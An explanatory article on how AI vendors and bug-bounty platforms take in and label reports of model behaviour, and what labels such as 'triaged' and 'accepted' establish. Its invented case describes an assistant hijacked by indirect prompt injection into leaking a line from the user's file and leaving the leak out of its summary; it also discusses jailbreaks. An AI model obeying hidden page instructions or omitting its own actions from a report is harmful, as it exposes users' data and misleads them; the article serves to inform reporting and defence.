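# What a vendor's acceptance of an AI behaviour report does and does not certify

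## How AI companies take in reports about model behaviour

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that run AI models or products accept behaviour reports from outsiders. These are reports that a model or product did something it should not have, whether or not anyone crossed a security boundary. The company, or vendor, may pay for the report, change something because of it, reject it or never answer. Vendors took much of this process from software security, including the status, a label such as "triaged", "duplicate", "won't fix" or "resolved" that a report carries in a tracking system. Reporters sometimes quote these labels later as evidence for what they found, and readers then have to work out what the vendor agreed to.

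In an invented case, a researcher gives an AI assistant access to one of her own files and asks it to summarise a web page she wrote, which contains text addressed to the assistant. In three of five attempts, a line from the file ends up on the page's server, and the summary does not mention the transfer. She reports this to the vendor, and the report's status changes to "triaged". Some months later, she writes in a grant application that "the vendor confirmed my finding that the model is deceptive".

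Security people call what she found indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or email, against its user's interest. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user writes the input that makes the model produce what its rules forbid.

In her one sentence the researcher asks the reader to accept at least six claims, and each needs its own evidence:

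1. The output occurred. A log of a single run settles this.
2. It recurs. Somebody has to repeat the run and count the failures as well as the successes.
3. It crosses a security boundary. The line reached someone whom the product's design should have kept out, and to judge that one has to know what the design permits.
4. It harms people. Her test harmed nobody, since she owned both the file and the page. The claim is about a stranger's page and a real user's file.
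5. Its cause is the one she proposes, deception.
6. It is new. Only someone who can search the earlier reports, including the vendor's private ones, can say.

The word "deceptive" is only a claim about cause, and a more ordinary explanation fits the same logs. The model may be unable to reliably tell its user's instructions from text in a page, and so followed both. It may then have left the leak out of the summary because the user had asked for a summary of the page, not a list of the model's actions. Choosing between these explanations would require different experiments, such as asking the assistant directly what it sent, or planting a harmless instruction and checking whether the summary omits that too.

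### What bug bounties are for

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward programme, is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports that meet published rules. In 1983, the Silicon Valley startup Hunter & Ready ran an early one, offering a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, according to *Bounties Mount for Bugs* in Communications of the ACM. Hundreds of organisations now run such schemes, and a rare, severe bug can earn up to $250,000.

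Companies still pay for knowledge of a defect that they can repair. Reporters can be paid even if they misunderstand why the defect exists, because the company needs the steps that trigger it far more than it needs an explanation. Neither Google nor Anthropic offers to peer-review research. Google states in *Our Rewards Philosophy* that it gives rewards "exclusively based on security impact". In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic describes its programme as a search for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code.

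*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, distinguishes three terms. A flaw, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and security professionals use the word for threats to software. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The leaking assistant has a flaw on any reading, and most security engineers would probably call it a vulnerability as well. It is not yet an incident, because the assistant has leaked only the researcher's text.

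Model behaviour fits this scheme badly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and collects the reasons vendors give for excluding AI problems. Five vendors cited lack of reproducibility. Two said they could not patch the problem; OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be fixed directly". Eight said reporters could not demonstrate enough impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour.

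Reproducibility is hard to establish partly because a few attempts can give a misleading rate. Ordinary software usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so one success is close to proof that the next attempt will work. A language model's output varies between runs. A leak with a true rate of 30 per cent would appear three or more times in five attempts about one time in six, suggesting a rate of at least 60 per cent. It could therefore seem to meet the requirement in OpenAI (2026) that leaks of this kind be reproducible at least half the time. The vendor may also be testing something slightly different from what the reporter used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version and the access channel, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

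Model behaviour is also harder to repair than a conventional bug, which an engineer can often trace to a faulty line. A model's tendency to obey text in web pages comes from its training, and Piao and colleagues ask how a data scientist is supposed to "patch" that without retraining the model. Harm also depends on use, since the same forbidden answer may be trivial for one person and dangerous in the hands of another. When Anthropic proposed its own jailbreak severity scale, it conceded that developers have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

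Piao and colleagues reply to this that the test should be whether somebody violated a security property, regardless of the mechanism. If private data leaks, the vendor should repair the leak whether the attacker exploited a database query or a language model. This seems right as a rule for running a bounty, and the invented report qualifies under it. But the rule is awkward for the researcher, because the vendor can accept her report, pay for it and act on it without needing to know why the model did what it did.

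### The path of a report

GitLab, which hosts software projects, publishes its internal instructions for handling bounty reports as *HackerOne Process*. GitLab is not an AI lab, and labs may arrange the steps differently, but it divides the work in a similar way to what Google describes for its own programme.

At intake, a company has not yet judged the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days, and separately promises to validate the vulnerabilities it recognises. OpenAI runs one bounty for security and another for safety, and the two teams may pass a report between them according to scope and ownership. A reporter who hears that "the safety team has it" has learned only who will read it. Triage, the first sorting, also assigns each report a priority. Google warns in its *Frequently asked questions* against reading much into that priority, because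 the company uses it only to sort incoming reports, and what looks severe at first may turn out to be a feature working as intended.

Report queues are currently overloaded because AI has made submissions almost effortless to produce. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, puts the growth in both good and bad reports at tenfold. By early October 2026, Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its reward programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the halt to invalid AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed reviewers. Google had warned of hallucinated bugs as early as March, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Reviewers with this workload have even less reason than before to spend time on a reporter's theory.

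Many vendors hire a platform such as HackerOne to do the first validation. In *The View from the Other Side*, Pohekar describes this job from her own experience as an analyst there. She and her colleagues remove duplicates and ineligible reports, follow the reporter's steps, rate severity by the impact the reporter has demonstrated, and pass the remaining reports to the vendor. They may be using the application for the first time. "We are just validating your research", she writes, meaning only that they confirm the steps work. For the leaking assistant, an analyst would set up the page and the file and check that the line arrives. Once it does, she can stop. She has no reason to ask whether the model deceived anyone, and no way to find out.

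The vendor's own security engineer reviews the report next. At Google, this person decides whether the report describes a security bug and, if so, reproduces it and assesses the impact. GitLab tells its engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's work, but also says in the same handbook that they usually trust it and don't necessarily validate a report a second time. Software automatically imports reports of medium and low severity into GitLab's issue tracker, where staff have a label for false positives. One stock reply that accompanies the word "triaged" is for reports whose severity or validity is still uncertain. So a report can get this far after a single reproduction by a contractor.

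When a GitLab report depends on a web page hosted elsewhere, the engineer must build a new demonstration instead of running the reporter's. This rule is meant to avoid malicious code, but it can also help test the reporter's claim. If the researcher's leak still happened with a page someone else had written, that would be evidence against the leak depending on a quirk of her wording. It would not favour either deception or plain obedience to the page as the explanation.

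The product team decides what to change and when. According to *A Look Inside Our Bug Bounty Process*, the owners of the affected system at Shopify help confirm earlier on that a report is valid, whereas GitLab prefers to involve product staff only after its security engineers have reproduced the problem. Product staff are the most likely to look for a cause, since, according to GitLab's instructions, it is difficult to find the root cause or check a fix without reliable steps. But they look for a cause that a change can remove. For the leaking assistant, they might restrict which addresses it can contact while it has a private file open. That could stop the leak completely without anyone learning why the model obeyed the page.

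A panel then sets the reward. At Google, senior members of the product security team meet weekly and need a quorum. They begin from the most dangerous attack they can think of, which may be worse than anything the reporter had in mind, and then weigh the type of exploit and the sensitivity of the product. Google warns that the panel can still decide that an accepted report is out of scope, a duplicate or a description of intended behaviour. GitLab has a simpler process, in which one colleague's thumbs-up approves an award for a low or medium report, and two approve a high or critical one. For Chrome's programme, Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* adds the quality of the report and any proposed patch to the considerations. The panels pay for severity, and a mistaken explanation doesn't make a leak less severe. Google typically pays once per "root cause", but its example is a service that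 accidentally switched off one protection in many places, so the phrase there means one thing to repair.

After the product team makes its change, a security engineer at Google verifies the fix and invites the reporter to try again. The engineer checks only whether the reported problem is gone. This check does not cover other ways of producing the same behaviour, or the same behaviour in another company's model.

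Disclosure, if it happens, is the last step. GitLab makes the issue public 90 days after the patch and may then publish the report itself, once staff have removed sensitive information. Google lets reporters request publication on its bug-hunting site only for reports with the status "Fixed", and checks them for personal data. Neither company describes checking whether the reporter's explanation is true. GitLab will disclose a report it rejected if the researcher insists, "regardless of quality", unless there is a good reason not to. If the vendor in the invented case published the researcher's report, her word "deceptive" could appear on the vendor's site without anyone there having assessed it.

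### Mailboxes, forms and the thumbs-down button

Many behaviour reports never go through a bounty programme. Anthropic directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to an email address, and its voluntary commitments page lists another for user safety. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors, including OpenAI, that exclude AI problems from their bounties but offer a similar, unpaid "back channel" for reporting them.

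Feedback sent through buttons inside products goes through another process. A ChatGPT user can press thumbs down and choose "Safety or Legal concern", and OpenAI tells users that its Model Quality team "may" review reported content. OpenAI also states on its model feedback form that it may use submissions for training and evaluations. Anthropic stores thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for up to five years and separates it from the user's identity before using it for analysis, research or training. A company can use a complaint in these ways without deciding whether it is correct, and the staff who use it may not know whom to answer.

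The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested one of these channels in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 harmful ChatGPT responses through OpenAI's reporting form for European users. Two weeks later they had received one reply, which came after seven days and did not identify which of the 20 reports it answered. The test covered one account and one batch of reports, and the lack of replies does not prove that no one read them. In *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, OpenAI states that it responds to user reports. This may describe a better process than the one CCDH encountered, or it may mean only that OpenAI acts on some reports without replying.

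An acknowledgement from a form or a mailbox shows only that the vendor received the report. If the researcher with the leaking assistant had sent her finding to a safety address and received a thank-you, she could cite the reply as evidence of the date the vendor received her message, but not as evidence that the leak occurred, because the person who thanked her may not have tried to reproduce it.

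## What each programme accepts and excludes

A report's status reflects a decision under one programme's rules, and those rules vary a good deal. Anthropic's model safety staff may still want to hear about a jailbreak that their security colleagues call "out of scope". A report that OpenAI accepts may concern a hijacked AI agent or a way around a limit on automated accounts. To interpret a status, readers therefore need to know the programme's name and its scope, meaning the products and kinds of problem that the vendor has agreed to consider.

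The reader also needs to know when the problem was disclosed, because vendors often change these rules. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, more than half concerning scope or eligibility. Anthropic applies the version in force at the time of disclosure, so its current page is a poor guide to a refusal from 2024.

### Google

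In October 2025, Google opened a reward programme for its AI products that covers eight kinds of harm. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* lists six of them: rogue actions, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, model theft, lasting manipulation of an AI's context, and bypasses of access controls. NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs* adds unauthorised use of a product and denial of service against other users. Google pays most for reports of rogue actions, in which an attacker changes a victim's account or data. In flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps, it pays up to $20,000 for these reports and up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data theft, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives $30,000 as the maximum for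 an outstanding report.

In each of these cases, someone other than the attacker loses something, even if the only loss is Google's control of a model. Google also treats an issue as AI-related only if interaction with a generative model is "an integral part" of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and it expects reporters to verify their reports before sending them.

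Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended). It does not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because it set the programme up to get security and abuse reports quickly and pay for them promptly. SecurityWeek adds that Google wants content reports sent through its products' feedback tools, with the model, context and other metadata. This makes some sense, since an engineer can do little with a strange answer without a record of the conversation that led to it. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google had given blunter reasons for excluding jailbreaks, saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating the problem "may be completely infeasible".

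Google's exclusion of "prompt injections" covers direct injection, where users type the hostile instruction into their own session. Read literally, it would also rule out the leaking assistant, but Google accepts leaks of sensitive information that the user did not approve, and indirect prompt injection is an obvious way to cause one. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new programme, made this distinction explicit. Google accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account. It rejected jailbreaks and factually wrong answers in the reporter's own session, along with harmful answers that anyone could already find online.

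Under those older rules, a reviewer could also take into account the most suspicious-looking part of the invented report, the omission from the summary, without deciding whether the assistant was being deceptive. Google set rewards by impact and probability, and the probability rating took into account how likely the victim was to discover the attack. When an assistant leaks a line and leaves the leak out of its summary, the victim is less likely to notice, so the omission could have raised the reward.

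No later version of the AI programme appears to have changed these lines, and the halt that Keverenge described did not apply to it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI at first excluded nearly all model safety issues. TechTarget reported that in 2023 OpenAI told reporters these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to submit them through a form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. It made an exception for issues with an additional security impact that its staff could verify directly. In its policy on public vulnerability identifiers, OpenAI (2025) still excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

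In March 2026 OpenAI added a second bounty, for safety problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The leaking assistant falls under the first item on its list, which covers cases where an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" into doing something harmful or leaking the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must occur at least 50 per cent of the time. Reporters can also submit other harmful actions by an agent if they can show plausible and material harm. The remaining items, which have little to do with how a model treats its users, are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans or controls on automation.

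Jailbreaks are outside this programme too. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information easily found with a search engine. It does run private campaigns on particular harms. One is a biology programme that pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for flaws that fit none of its categories if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its 2023 refusal also used the word "discrete". OpenAI now considers more kinds of harm, but it still prefers problems that can be fixed one at a time. The top safety reward, $7,500, goes to severe and consistently reproducible reports that include recommended mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and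 Safety Risks*.

The security bounty has a much higher ceiling. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced base rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Average payments are much smaller. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found an average of about $591 for security reports over three months, and $500 for the two safety reports that OpenAI had rewarded within days of the safety bounty's launch.

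OpenAI's two teams can pass reports to each other, so a reporter might not get to choose which team's rules apply. A report of a leak that the safety team would have accepted as a case of agent hijacking may go to engineers who look for a breach of confidentiality in OpenAI's systems. If the engineers decline the report, they don't necessarily disagree with the safety team about what the agent did.

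### Anthropic

Anthropic also separates the two subjects, but divides them differently. In the latest version found, dated 7 May 2026, its security bounty covers infrastructure and code but not "model content and responses". Jailbreaks and other content reports go to a mailbox, for which the policy states no reward or deadline.

Anthropic has also paid outsiders for one kind of model safety finding. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, according to Quinn. Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "actively seek[s]" reports on model safety concerns, and they place it among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports. The statements that Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its bounty and that it pays for them can therefore both be true, because they can refer to different bounties.

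Even within "infrastructure and code", whether Anthropic accepts a report depends largely on what it designed the product to allow. Claude Code, its coding agent, normally asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass the approval prompt, but warns that it will probably close many as duplicates because a fix is already under way. Claude Code also has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then execute those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user turned the mode on. In both cases, a computer may run something its owner never individually approved, but only the first involves a boundary that Anthropic had promised to keep. Nobody could tell this from a log of the run alone.

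### Microsoft

Most companies use severity ratings to decide how fast to act and how much to pay, but Microsoft also uses them to decide which reports to accept. The 20 October 2026 revision of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer AI assistant, accepts only vulnerabilities that Microsoft rates Critical, Important or Moderate and that reporters can reproduce on the latest version. For AI products, staff take the rating from a published severity classification.

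In the November 2024 copy, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection is rated Critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is rated Important if the user has to do something, such as click a link. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately, under its responsible AI principles. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the vendor, is "not in scope".

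The reasoning goes back to 2023, when Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that the ability to insert text into a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The inserted text has to change the model's behaviour substantially, for instance by making it perform a completely different task, and the effect has to reach someone besides the attacker. At that time Microsoft gave a higher severity to a manipulated response that other users would see. The table of November 2024 is stricter. Suppose a hostile web page makes an assistant falsely tell a user that a shop has gone bankrupt. The reporter would have had a decent case for a vulnerability under the 2023 explanation, but Microsoft would probably file the report as content under the later table. According to the Copilot page, Microsoft also removed one type of vulnerability, model manipulation,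 from its awards in September 2025 to match the classification.

Several of the other exclusions on the Copilot page can apply even when the behaviour is real and serious. Microsoft normally pays nothing for types of vulnerability for which it is already investigating "broad mitigations", so a reporter could lose a reward because Microsoft takes the problem seriously. Microsoft also sends people who find vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, so the reporter has to work out whether the model or what Microsoft built around it made Copilot misbehave. Reporters can still submit content reports through Microsoft's security portal, under the heading "AI derived harm".

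### How other vendors compare

These four publish far more than most vendors. Piao and colleagues took 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found no public reporting channel at 36 per cent of them. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI problems. Vendors that don't mention such problems may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it had patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on a user's machine.

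Among the vendors that did address AI, the answer depended heavily on how they described the problem:

| Kind of problem | Vendors that accept it | Vendors that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
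| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The paper's percentages for harmful output and for hallucination vary between passages, so the counts are safer to quote. The counts are small, however, and some of the categories overlap. For example, a successful prompt injection may well give an attacker access to somebody's data, so a vendor that excludes prompt injection may still accept a report of the resulting data access.

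Another reason four vendors gave for refusing reports was that they considered the risk low enough to accept. GitHub, for example, wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Amazon thought that hallucinations and similar problems might be only "about responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact" for it to verify. Amazon could make this objection without reading any individual report, because it applies to the type of report.

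Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, two months before Google opened its AI programme and seven months before OpenAI opened its safety bounty, so some of their findings are out of date. For example, OpenAI's unpaid back channel is no longer the only route for reporting a hijacked agent. The contrast in the table has held up better, since both new programmes reward attacks that expose a victim's data and exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

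### Should a vendor judge only by outcome?

The best argument for these rules is that reviewers can apply them. Two engineers who look at the same server log will nearly always agree on whether the line from the private file reached the other server. They would have much more trouble agreeing on whether an answer about explosives was harmful. An engineer can also do something about a leak. Vendors can reasonably ask why AI products should carry a duty that other software doesn't. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving the grammar of an abusive letter.

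But such rules exclude much of what people complain about. The same study used 320 incidents involving vendors in its sample, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Content problems accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents (26 per cent discrimination and toxic content, 15 per cent misinformation), but only 5 per cent of the vendors accepted content safety reports. Compromised privacy, which a bounty is well suited to catch, accounted for 11 per cent. OpenAI appeared most often in misinformation incidents, and it described such issues as "strictly out of scope" for its bounty.

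The comparison probably overstates the gap. The database relies on journalists and members of the public, who notice a chatbot's false claim about a politician far more easily than a data leak that an engineer quietly fixed. Incidents also differ from bug reports, since one unrepaired flaw may harm thousands of people. The vendors don't deny that their models produce misinformation or abuse, but they argue that a bounty is the wrong tool for dealing with it.

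They seem to be right on that narrow point. Finding out whether a model gives women worse career advice requires comparing many conversations, which one reporter with one transcript can't do. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for safety reports, monitoring of trends, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm, rather than asking vendors to put such problems in scope. In the meantime, the excluded reports go to feedback buttons and mailboxes, and the reporter may never hear back. A vendor could therefore have a long public record of accepted data leak reports and no record of accepted misinformation reports, which would show only which reports it had invited.

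### Two reports under four sets of rules

Suppose the assistant in the invented case had belonged to each of the four vendors in turn, and the researcher had sent each of them the same five logs.

At Google she has a good claim, because the assistant sent sensitive data to someone else without the user's approval. The report could earn up to $15,000 if the assistant is a flagship product. The report's title might matter, though. Presented as a leak, it fits one of Google's eight categories, but if she presents the same logs as evidence of a deceptive model, with the leak as an illustration, a hurried reviewer could take the report for an alignment issue and close it.

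OpenAI's safety team would recognise the researcher's case as a hijacked agent. The agent leaked a line from her own test file in three of five attempts, which nominally meets the reproducibility threshold, but she would also have to explain why that line can stand in for sensitive information. OpenAI might then pass the report to its security team.

In her test, the user asked for a summary of the page, a detail she may not have thought worth mentioning. Microsoft would rate the leak Important if it counts that request as user interaction, and Critical if it doesn't. For information disclosure in Copilot, Microsoft lists $6,000 for a complete report rated Important and $12,000 for one rated Critical. She could also get nothing if Microsoft were already working on a broad defence against injections of this type.

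Anthropic's decision is the hardest to predict. Its policy does not mention prompt injection by name. If the product had a check that should have blocked the transfer, and the page's text bypassed it, she can argue that the code failed. If there was no such check and the model followed the page's instructions, Anthropic's staff could treat the leak as a model response issue and direct her to the mailbox. To make the stronger argument, she would need to know how Anthropic built the product, which she can't tell from her logs.

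None of the four programmes would penalise her for attacking only herself. Google told reporters in its abuse rules to target only their own accounts, and Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise anyone else's. Reviewers under such rules therefore have to imagine the victim, and even a report they accept at the highest severity will usually not describe anyone who was actually harmed.

All four vendors would normally decline to pay for a jailbreak in which a user, in their own session, talks a model into giving instructions that it should have refused but that are already easy to find online. Google directs the user to the feedback tools in its products, OpenAI to its separate channels for safety reports, and Anthropic to its mailbox. Microsoft takes the report through the same portal as its security vulnerabilities, so the user could receive correspondence from its security response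 centre about something that Microsoft does not class as a vulnerability.

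## What "triaged" and "accepted" establish

When a report is marked "triaged", somebody may already have reproduced the behaviour, or nobody may have tried yet, because platforms and vendors write their own definitions of the term. "Accepted" varies too. At Google, a report can keep that label for months after the company has decided the product works as it should.

### "Triaged" on four systems

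On HackerOne, "triaged" is a fairly strong label. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, it means that someone has validated the report and sent it on for repair, and that the vulnerability should be considered live and reproducible while the label stays. Vendors that hire HackerOne's analysts also have an earlier status, "pending program review", which means that the analysts have done a first validation but the vendor has not yet done its own. Both the status and the severity may still change at that stage. HackerOne also warns that, in rare cases, further review changes a "triaged" report to "duplicate" or to "informative", which means that the report needs no action.

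Google uses the same word for an earlier stage. In its list of statuses as of September 2025, a "triaged" report is one that the security engineer has not yet judged and may not have tried to reproduce. Google says a report may stay in this state for a couple of weeks. The status shown as "Triaged" on the bug-hunting website appears as "Assigned" in Google's Issue Tracker, so two screenshots of one report taken on the same day can seem to show different statuses.

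Bugcrowd, another platform, defines "triaged" differently for customers and researchers. *Assigning Submission Statuses*, written for customers, defines a triaged report as one that a Bugcrowd engineer has confirmed as valid and unique, ready for the customer to accept. In its guide for researchers, Bugcrowd describes it as a report that "may be valid, but needs to be reviewed again and validated". Perhaps the company doesn't want reporters to count on a payment before the customer has agreed. Still, reporters who cite the customer definition are claiming more than Bugcrowd has told them.

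The two guides also differ on "informational", a status for valid reports that the customer won't act on. The guide for customers lists it under "accepted", while the guide for researchers lists it under "rejected". Anyone who says a report was "accepted on Bugcrowd" should therefore give the exact status.

At Intigriti, a fourth system, the platform's staff try to reproduce the problem and check that it is in scope during "triage". Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* lists "pending" next, for reports that await the customer's own validation. Most of these have passed triage, but in some setups reports become pending without anyone at Intigriti having looked at them. "Accepted" comes last and means the customer's team has validated the vulnerability.

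| System | Status | Where the report stands | What a reporter can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Pending program review | HackerOne has done a first validation; the vendor has yet to review it | "HackerOne's analysts validated my report" |
| HackerOne | Triaged | Validated and sent for repair | "The programme validated my report and sent it for repair" |
| Google | Triaged | An engineer has yet to decide whether it is a security bug | "Google is looking into my report" |
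| Google | Accepted | An engineer has decided to file a bug; the reward panel may still disagree | "A Google engineer filed a bug based on my report" |
| Bugcrowd | Triaged | Valid and unique (customer guide) or possibly valid (researcher guide) | "A Bugcrowd engineer reviewed my report" |
| Intigriti | Triage | Staff are reproducing it and checking scope | "Intigriti is checking my report" |
| Intigriti | Pending | The vendor has yet to validate it | "My report is waiting for the vendor" |
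| Intigriti | Accepted | The vendor has validated it | "The vendor validated the vulnerability I reported" |

If the leaking assistant's vendor used HackerOne, the researcher could write that the programme had validated her report of a leak. She should still check how that vendor uses "triaged", because GitLab, for example, uses it more loosely than HackerOne's definition allows.

### Google's "accepted" and its priority labels

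A report to Google becomes "accepted" when a security engineer decides to contact the product team and file a bug. This establishes more than "triaged", because an employee has judged the matter worth a colleague's time. The reward panel votes afterwards, usually within two to three weeks, and can still turn the report down. Google's definition of "accepted" also covers reports whose bug the product team has not fixed or whose fix the security team has not verified, so a report can stay "accepted" long after the panel votes.

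Reading "Accepted" by Google's general Issue Tracker documentation instead of its bug-hunting definition makes the label seem stronger than it is. In the general documentation, Google defines "In Progress (Accepted)" as meaning that the assignee has acknowledged the issue and begun work, but warns that teams generally define statuses differently. Under the bug-hunting definition, an engineer has filed a bug, and the product team may not have opened it yet.

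Priority labels are also easy to misread. On a vulnerability report, the priority only orders the queue, and it is set before an engineer has established that the problem exists. Issue Tracker's scale runs from P0, for problems that need immediate attention, to P4, for those that someone should get to eventually. The general documentation describes a P1 issue as one that significantly affects a large percentage of users, but a P1 label on a vulnerability report doesn't establish that impact.

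That is a sensible way to run a queue of around 200 reports a week. If someone alleges that an attacker can take over a company's cloud account, an engineer should read the report soon, even if it is probably mistaken, because a two-week delay would be very damaging if the allegation were true. A high priority may therefore reflect what the reporter claimed as much as anything Google found. The panel later relies on the severity and impact of the internal bug, and Google says it might pay a substantial reward for a report that entered the queue as P4.

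### The ConfigConfusion report

The clearest public record of a report going through these stages concerns cloud software rather than an AI model. Config Connector is a Google tool that lets companies manage their Google Cloud resources through Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The tool uses its own account to make changes in Google Cloud on behalf of users who may have no account there. *ConfigConfusion* (O'Leary, 2026) reports that the tool doesn't check whether those users are authorised to make the changes they request. If a company has given the tool's account power over the whole organisation, a user with access to one small part of the company's Kubernetes system could become the owner of everything it keeps in Google Cloud.

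O'Leary, a security researcher, reported this on 8 March 2026. On 27 March a Google security engineer replied "Nice catch!", told him a bug was now with the product team, and promised to work with that team to address it. The engineer also suggested that he review his payment settings. The report now had priority P1, severity S1 and the status "In Progress (Accepted)".

Eleven days later, on 7 April, O'Leary got an email from an account called Google Security Bot. The reward panel had decided that the security impact did not meet its criteria, and the software was "working as intended". The Register, a technology news site, saw the email and covered the case on 18 June, the day O'Leary published his account. Its article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Told Researcher 'Nice Catch!' Then Denied Bug Bounty*, adds that the panel's decision did "not mean that the product team won't fix the issue".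 On 1 May Google told MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, that it did not believe the issue was a vulnerability. In mid-June the issue was still not fixed, and the report was still marked P1, S1 and accepted.

O'Leary presents the March reply as proof that Google had recognised a valid vulnerability, but parts of it are weaker evidence than they look. "Nice catch!" is probably a stock phrase. The bug hunter xdavidhu received it in March 2021, followed by nearly the same sentence about filing a bug and a note that the panel had not yet evaluated the report. *Bypassing GCP Org Policy with Custom Metadata* (Traxler, 2021) describes a finding that received the same phrase that August, which Google considered new and Traxler considered a repeat.

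The priority was also lower than O'Leary suggests. P0 ranks above P1, though he calls P1/S1 Google's "highest severity" and Antipov (2026), in *Сначала пряник, потом кнут* ("First the carrot, then the stick"), describes it as the maximum. Another bug hunter, brutecat, had a report marked P0/S0 within hours. In O'Leary's summary of events, the engineer tells him to set up payment for "your reward", but the engineer wrote "your potential reward" in the message O'Leary reproduces further down.

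O'Leary also writes that an automated bot overruled a human reviewer. The bot delivered the message, but according to the message, the panel made the decision. Google's published process allows for this sequence, in which an engineer files a bug and the panel then finds that the product is behaving as designed. The engineer's reply is still evidence that one person at Google read the report and, on 27 March, considered it worth filing.

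#### The case for each side

Google gave The Register two reasons for refusing. The attack works only if the customer has made Config Connector's account an organisation administrator, which goes against Google's published advice to give each account no more power than it needs. The attacker must also already have access to the customer's systems. Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for Config Controller* does contain this advice, suggesting broad roles only for experiments outside production, before the customer decides on "the most limited permissions". A commenter on Slashdot found a line in Google's bounty rules that excludes "insecure customer configurations". Google had also warned in *Auth Bypass Bugs* that a report of this general kind may lead only to a change in the documentation.

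In Antipov's summary, O'Leary replies that the fault is the tool's failure to check whether the person giving it orders has the authority to do so, not the privileged account. He adds that Google fixed the same pattern in two earlier cases, ImageRunner and ConfusedComposer. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also give him some support. In March 2025, they listed authorisation flaws as in scope and had a reward category for attackers who already belonged to the victim's organisation. The attacker's need for a foothold is therefore a poor reason to refuse the report. Google's other reason is better, because the category applied where such membership was the only precondition, and O'Leary's attack also needs a customer who has given the tool too much power.

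The security company Varonis examined the dispute in August. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Varonis, 2026) calls Google's explanation "technically accurate" but faults the documentation. Administrators decide what a team may request in Kubernetes separately from what the tool's account may do in Google Cloud, and nothing makes it obvious that allowing the team's requests can also give it the account's powers. It is also difficult to work out exactly which permissions the tool needs, so even careful administrators may grant too many.

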